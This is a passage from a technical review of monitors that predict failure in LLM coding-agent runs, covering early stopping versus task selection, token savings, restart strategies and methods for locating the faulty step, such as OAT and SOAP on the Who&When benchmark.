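However, the researchers do not report whether they refitted Dubey's monitor to successful runs from SWE-rebench, which is a serious gap in the comparison. When Dubey applied a monitor fitted to one language model's runs to another model's runs, the AUROC was 0.527. Refitting the monitor to the second model's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. If the monitor was not refitted for SWE-rebench, its low scores may be due more to the lack of refitting than to any limit of learning from successes. EarlyEval was also tested outside its usual conditions, since it normally trains on other agents' attempts at the same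 tasks it will judge.

Dubey's 0.885 was measured on failures introduced on purpose, such as corrupted tool results and endless loops. Of 30 runs without such interference, 11 failed, and the monitor ranked those failures no better than chance. It did better on 1,882 agent runs from another project, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught only 4.8 percent of the failures in those runs.

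Removing token uncertainty from Dubey's monitor left its average AUROC unchanged to three decimal places across four collections. Token uncertainty therefore added nothing to the monitor's other signals, although it might still be useful alone.

### Stopping a run or choosing another task

A monitor can save computation by stopping runs that are likely to fail. To test whether this helps, the researchers gave an agent a fixed budget of tokens and counted how many different tasks it solved. Whenever a policy chose a task, they replayed one of that task's ten recorded runs, drawn at random, and subtracted the tokens it had used from the budget. If the monitor stopped the run, they subtracted only the tokens used up to the alarm.

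The main alternative to stopping runs was a policy for choosing which tasks to run. It estimated each task's success rate, starting from another model's results on the same tasks, and favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. With 2 million tokens and Qwen3.6-35B, it solved 162 of 500 tasks, compared with 53 when the tasks were taken in turn. A policy that knew the true success rates solved 173.

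The researchers then used the other model, Laguna-XS.2, with a monitor that judged each run after five turns. Using the monitor to stop runs, without choosing which tasks to run, solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks did, and no more than taking the tasks in turn. With the monitor added, the task-choosing policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

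A small calculation shows why stopping runs early often fails to increase the number of tasks an agent solves per unit of compute. Suppose 100 runs use one unit each and half of them succeed. A monitor judges each run a fifth of the way through, and stops 30 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes. It stops 25 runs, which saves 20 percent of the compute but also loses 20 percent of the successes, so the agent solves as many tasks per unit as before. If the tasks are easier and the agent solves 90 percent of them, the same monitor stops 3 failures and 18 successes, and the agent solves fewer tasks per unit than it would without the monitor.

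The researchers simulated monitors with different levels of accuracy to find out how good a monitor would need to be. With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs after five turns began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC was about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, the threshold was about 0.93. The real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

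Choosing tasks is only possible when any solved task is as good as another, so it doesn't help someone who needs a particular bug fixed. The policy also had an advantage because it was given each task's average token use and, in its best results, another model's record on the same tasks. A record from a less similar setting made the results worse. On SWE-rebench at 2 million tokens, the policy solved 46 tasks with such a record and 53 without one.

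### Systems that report savings

Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval, which stops an agent's test run early and predicts its outcome. They report that on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 35 percent of runs and predicted 95 percent of their outcomes correctly. This cut the number of steps by 26 percent and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Across three benchmarks, EarlyEval cut steps by 13 to 26 percent and predicted 89 to 97 percent of outcomes correctly.

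Mistakes by such a monitor do less harm on a benchmark than in real work. Stopping a run that would have succeeded makes one result wrong, but nobody loses finished work, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Knowing which tasks are hard also helps the monitor on a benchmark, but a monitor that relies on this knowledge could underrate a new agent that solves tasks earlier agents failed. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where only the failure trees could stop a run, one of the three best agents lost 4.6 points, compared with an average loss of 2.0.

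In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stop runs to save or reuse the computation. Their monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. Part of its training uses pairs of runs from the same task, one successful and one failed, taken at about the same stage. Because both runs share a task, recognising that the task is hard does not help to tell them apart. FailFast is also trained on how many of the task's tests the unfinished code already passes. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

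They trained one version on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and applied it to four models on 100 new tasks. The table gives the share of tokens saved when the threshold allows alarms on about 5 percent of successful runs. AgentStop is an earlier monitor that trains decision trees on token probabilities, token counts and repeated steps.

| Model running the agent | FailFast | AgentStop | Number of steps only |
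|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | – | 12.0% |

At this threshold, AgentStop saved hardly more than a rule that stops long runs. This is further evidence that token probabilities are weak predictors of how an agent's run will turn out, even when they are fed to a trained model. AgentStop has no result for Gemini 3 Flash because that service does not provide token probabilities.

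FailFast saves enough tokens to be worthwhile by the earlier calculation. For Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped 13.4 percent of runs, about a quarter of which would have succeeded. The success rate would fall from 66.6 to 63.4 percent and token use would fall by a fifth, so the agent would solve about 20 percent more tasks per token. Wang, Lyu and colleagues did not compare FailFast with choosing which tasks to attempt, and they report no within-task AUROC. When they removed the agent's recent steps from FailFast's input, the share of failures it caught fell from 30.5 to 22.8 percent. The recent steps therefore add information, but the task description and the number of steps account for much of the result.

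Their restart experiments also suggest that task difficulty matters. With a threshold that allowed alarms on 25 percent of successful runs, restarting flagged runs from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent and used 18 percent more tokens. When a flagged run would have failed, a fresh attempt solved the task at most about a fifth of the time, so most of those failures were on tasks that the model usually can't solve. Letting the new attempt inspect and reuse the old one's code raised the success rate to 71.8 percent and used 44 percent more tokens. This can be worthwhile for someone who needs the task done, although the agent solves fewer tasks per token.

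The difference in timing helps explain how these savings are possible despite the weak early signals. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked when things went wrong in 1,184 failed runs by command-line programming agents. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible signs of failure by about step 16. A monitor that judges a run after five turns therefore often does so before the agent has made its decisive error. By step 20, when FailFast becomes active, signs of failure are usually visible, but the best time to intervene may have passed.

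### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, an engineer wants to know which step caused the failure. Here too, some methods learn from successes and others from failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAT, a model trained on about 100 successful runs. OAT learns how an agent's hidden states normally change from step to step and gives high scores to steps that depart from that pattern. Conformal prediction on held-out successes sets the threshold, much as it does for robots.

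On failed runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, OAT identified the faulty steps with an F1 score of 0.435. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.181 when asked to do the same. A standard method that looks for unusual steps one at a time scored 0.411, so most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 came from looking for unusual hidden states, and modelling how those states changed over time added little.

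Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, learn from failed runs instead. Nobody has to mark the faulty steps in the runs that their method, SOAP, learns from. It finds the main directions along which the hidden states in those runs vary, keeps a selected group of them, and gives a high score to steps that have little in those directions. Because one mistake often causes conspicuous trouble later, SOAP then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they drew on:

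final score of a step = its own score + γ × (weighted average score of later steps)

The weights come from the language model's attention, and γ lies between 0 and 1.

In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reported that SOAP beat OAT on all five of their test sets. The most informative results come from changing only the runs SOAP learns from. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in which each method picked the labelled step. Its two test sets come from the Who&When benchmark, and their runs average about 9 and 52 steps.

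| Method | Learns from | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| OAT | Successes, other benchmark | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| SOAP | Nothing (random directions) | 33.3 | 25.3 |
| SOAP | Successes, other benchmark | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| SOAP | Failures, other benchmark | 42.9 | 28.7 |
| SOAP | Failures, same benchmark | 47.6 | 34.5 |

SOAP leads OAT by 31 points on short runs, but training on failures instead of successes from the same source accounts for only 5 of those points, and for none of the lead on long runs. With a second language model, training on failures added 4 points on short runs and 2 on long ones. Each test used only 63 short runs or 29 long ones, so these differences could be due to chance. Most of SOAP's lead evidently comes from the method itself and from learning on the benchmark it is tested on. SOAP also benefited from labels, because the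 researchers chose its settings using the marked steps in a fifth of the runs.

An uncertainty score did badly at the same task. It picked the step whose words a language model assigned the lowest probability, and was right in 3.7 percent of short runs, well below random guessing, and 8.1 percent of long ones. A different model had written the words, so this does not test the agent's own uncertainty.

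The labels are open to dispute. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 88 of the Who&When runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. In 37 of them, it placed the origin before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The decisive step is defined differently, as the one whose correction would have saved the run, and the language model may also have made mistakes. But if an earlier fault did cause the failure, a method that finds it is marked wrong. A separate text search found that in 26 of the 58 runs in the long set, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written.
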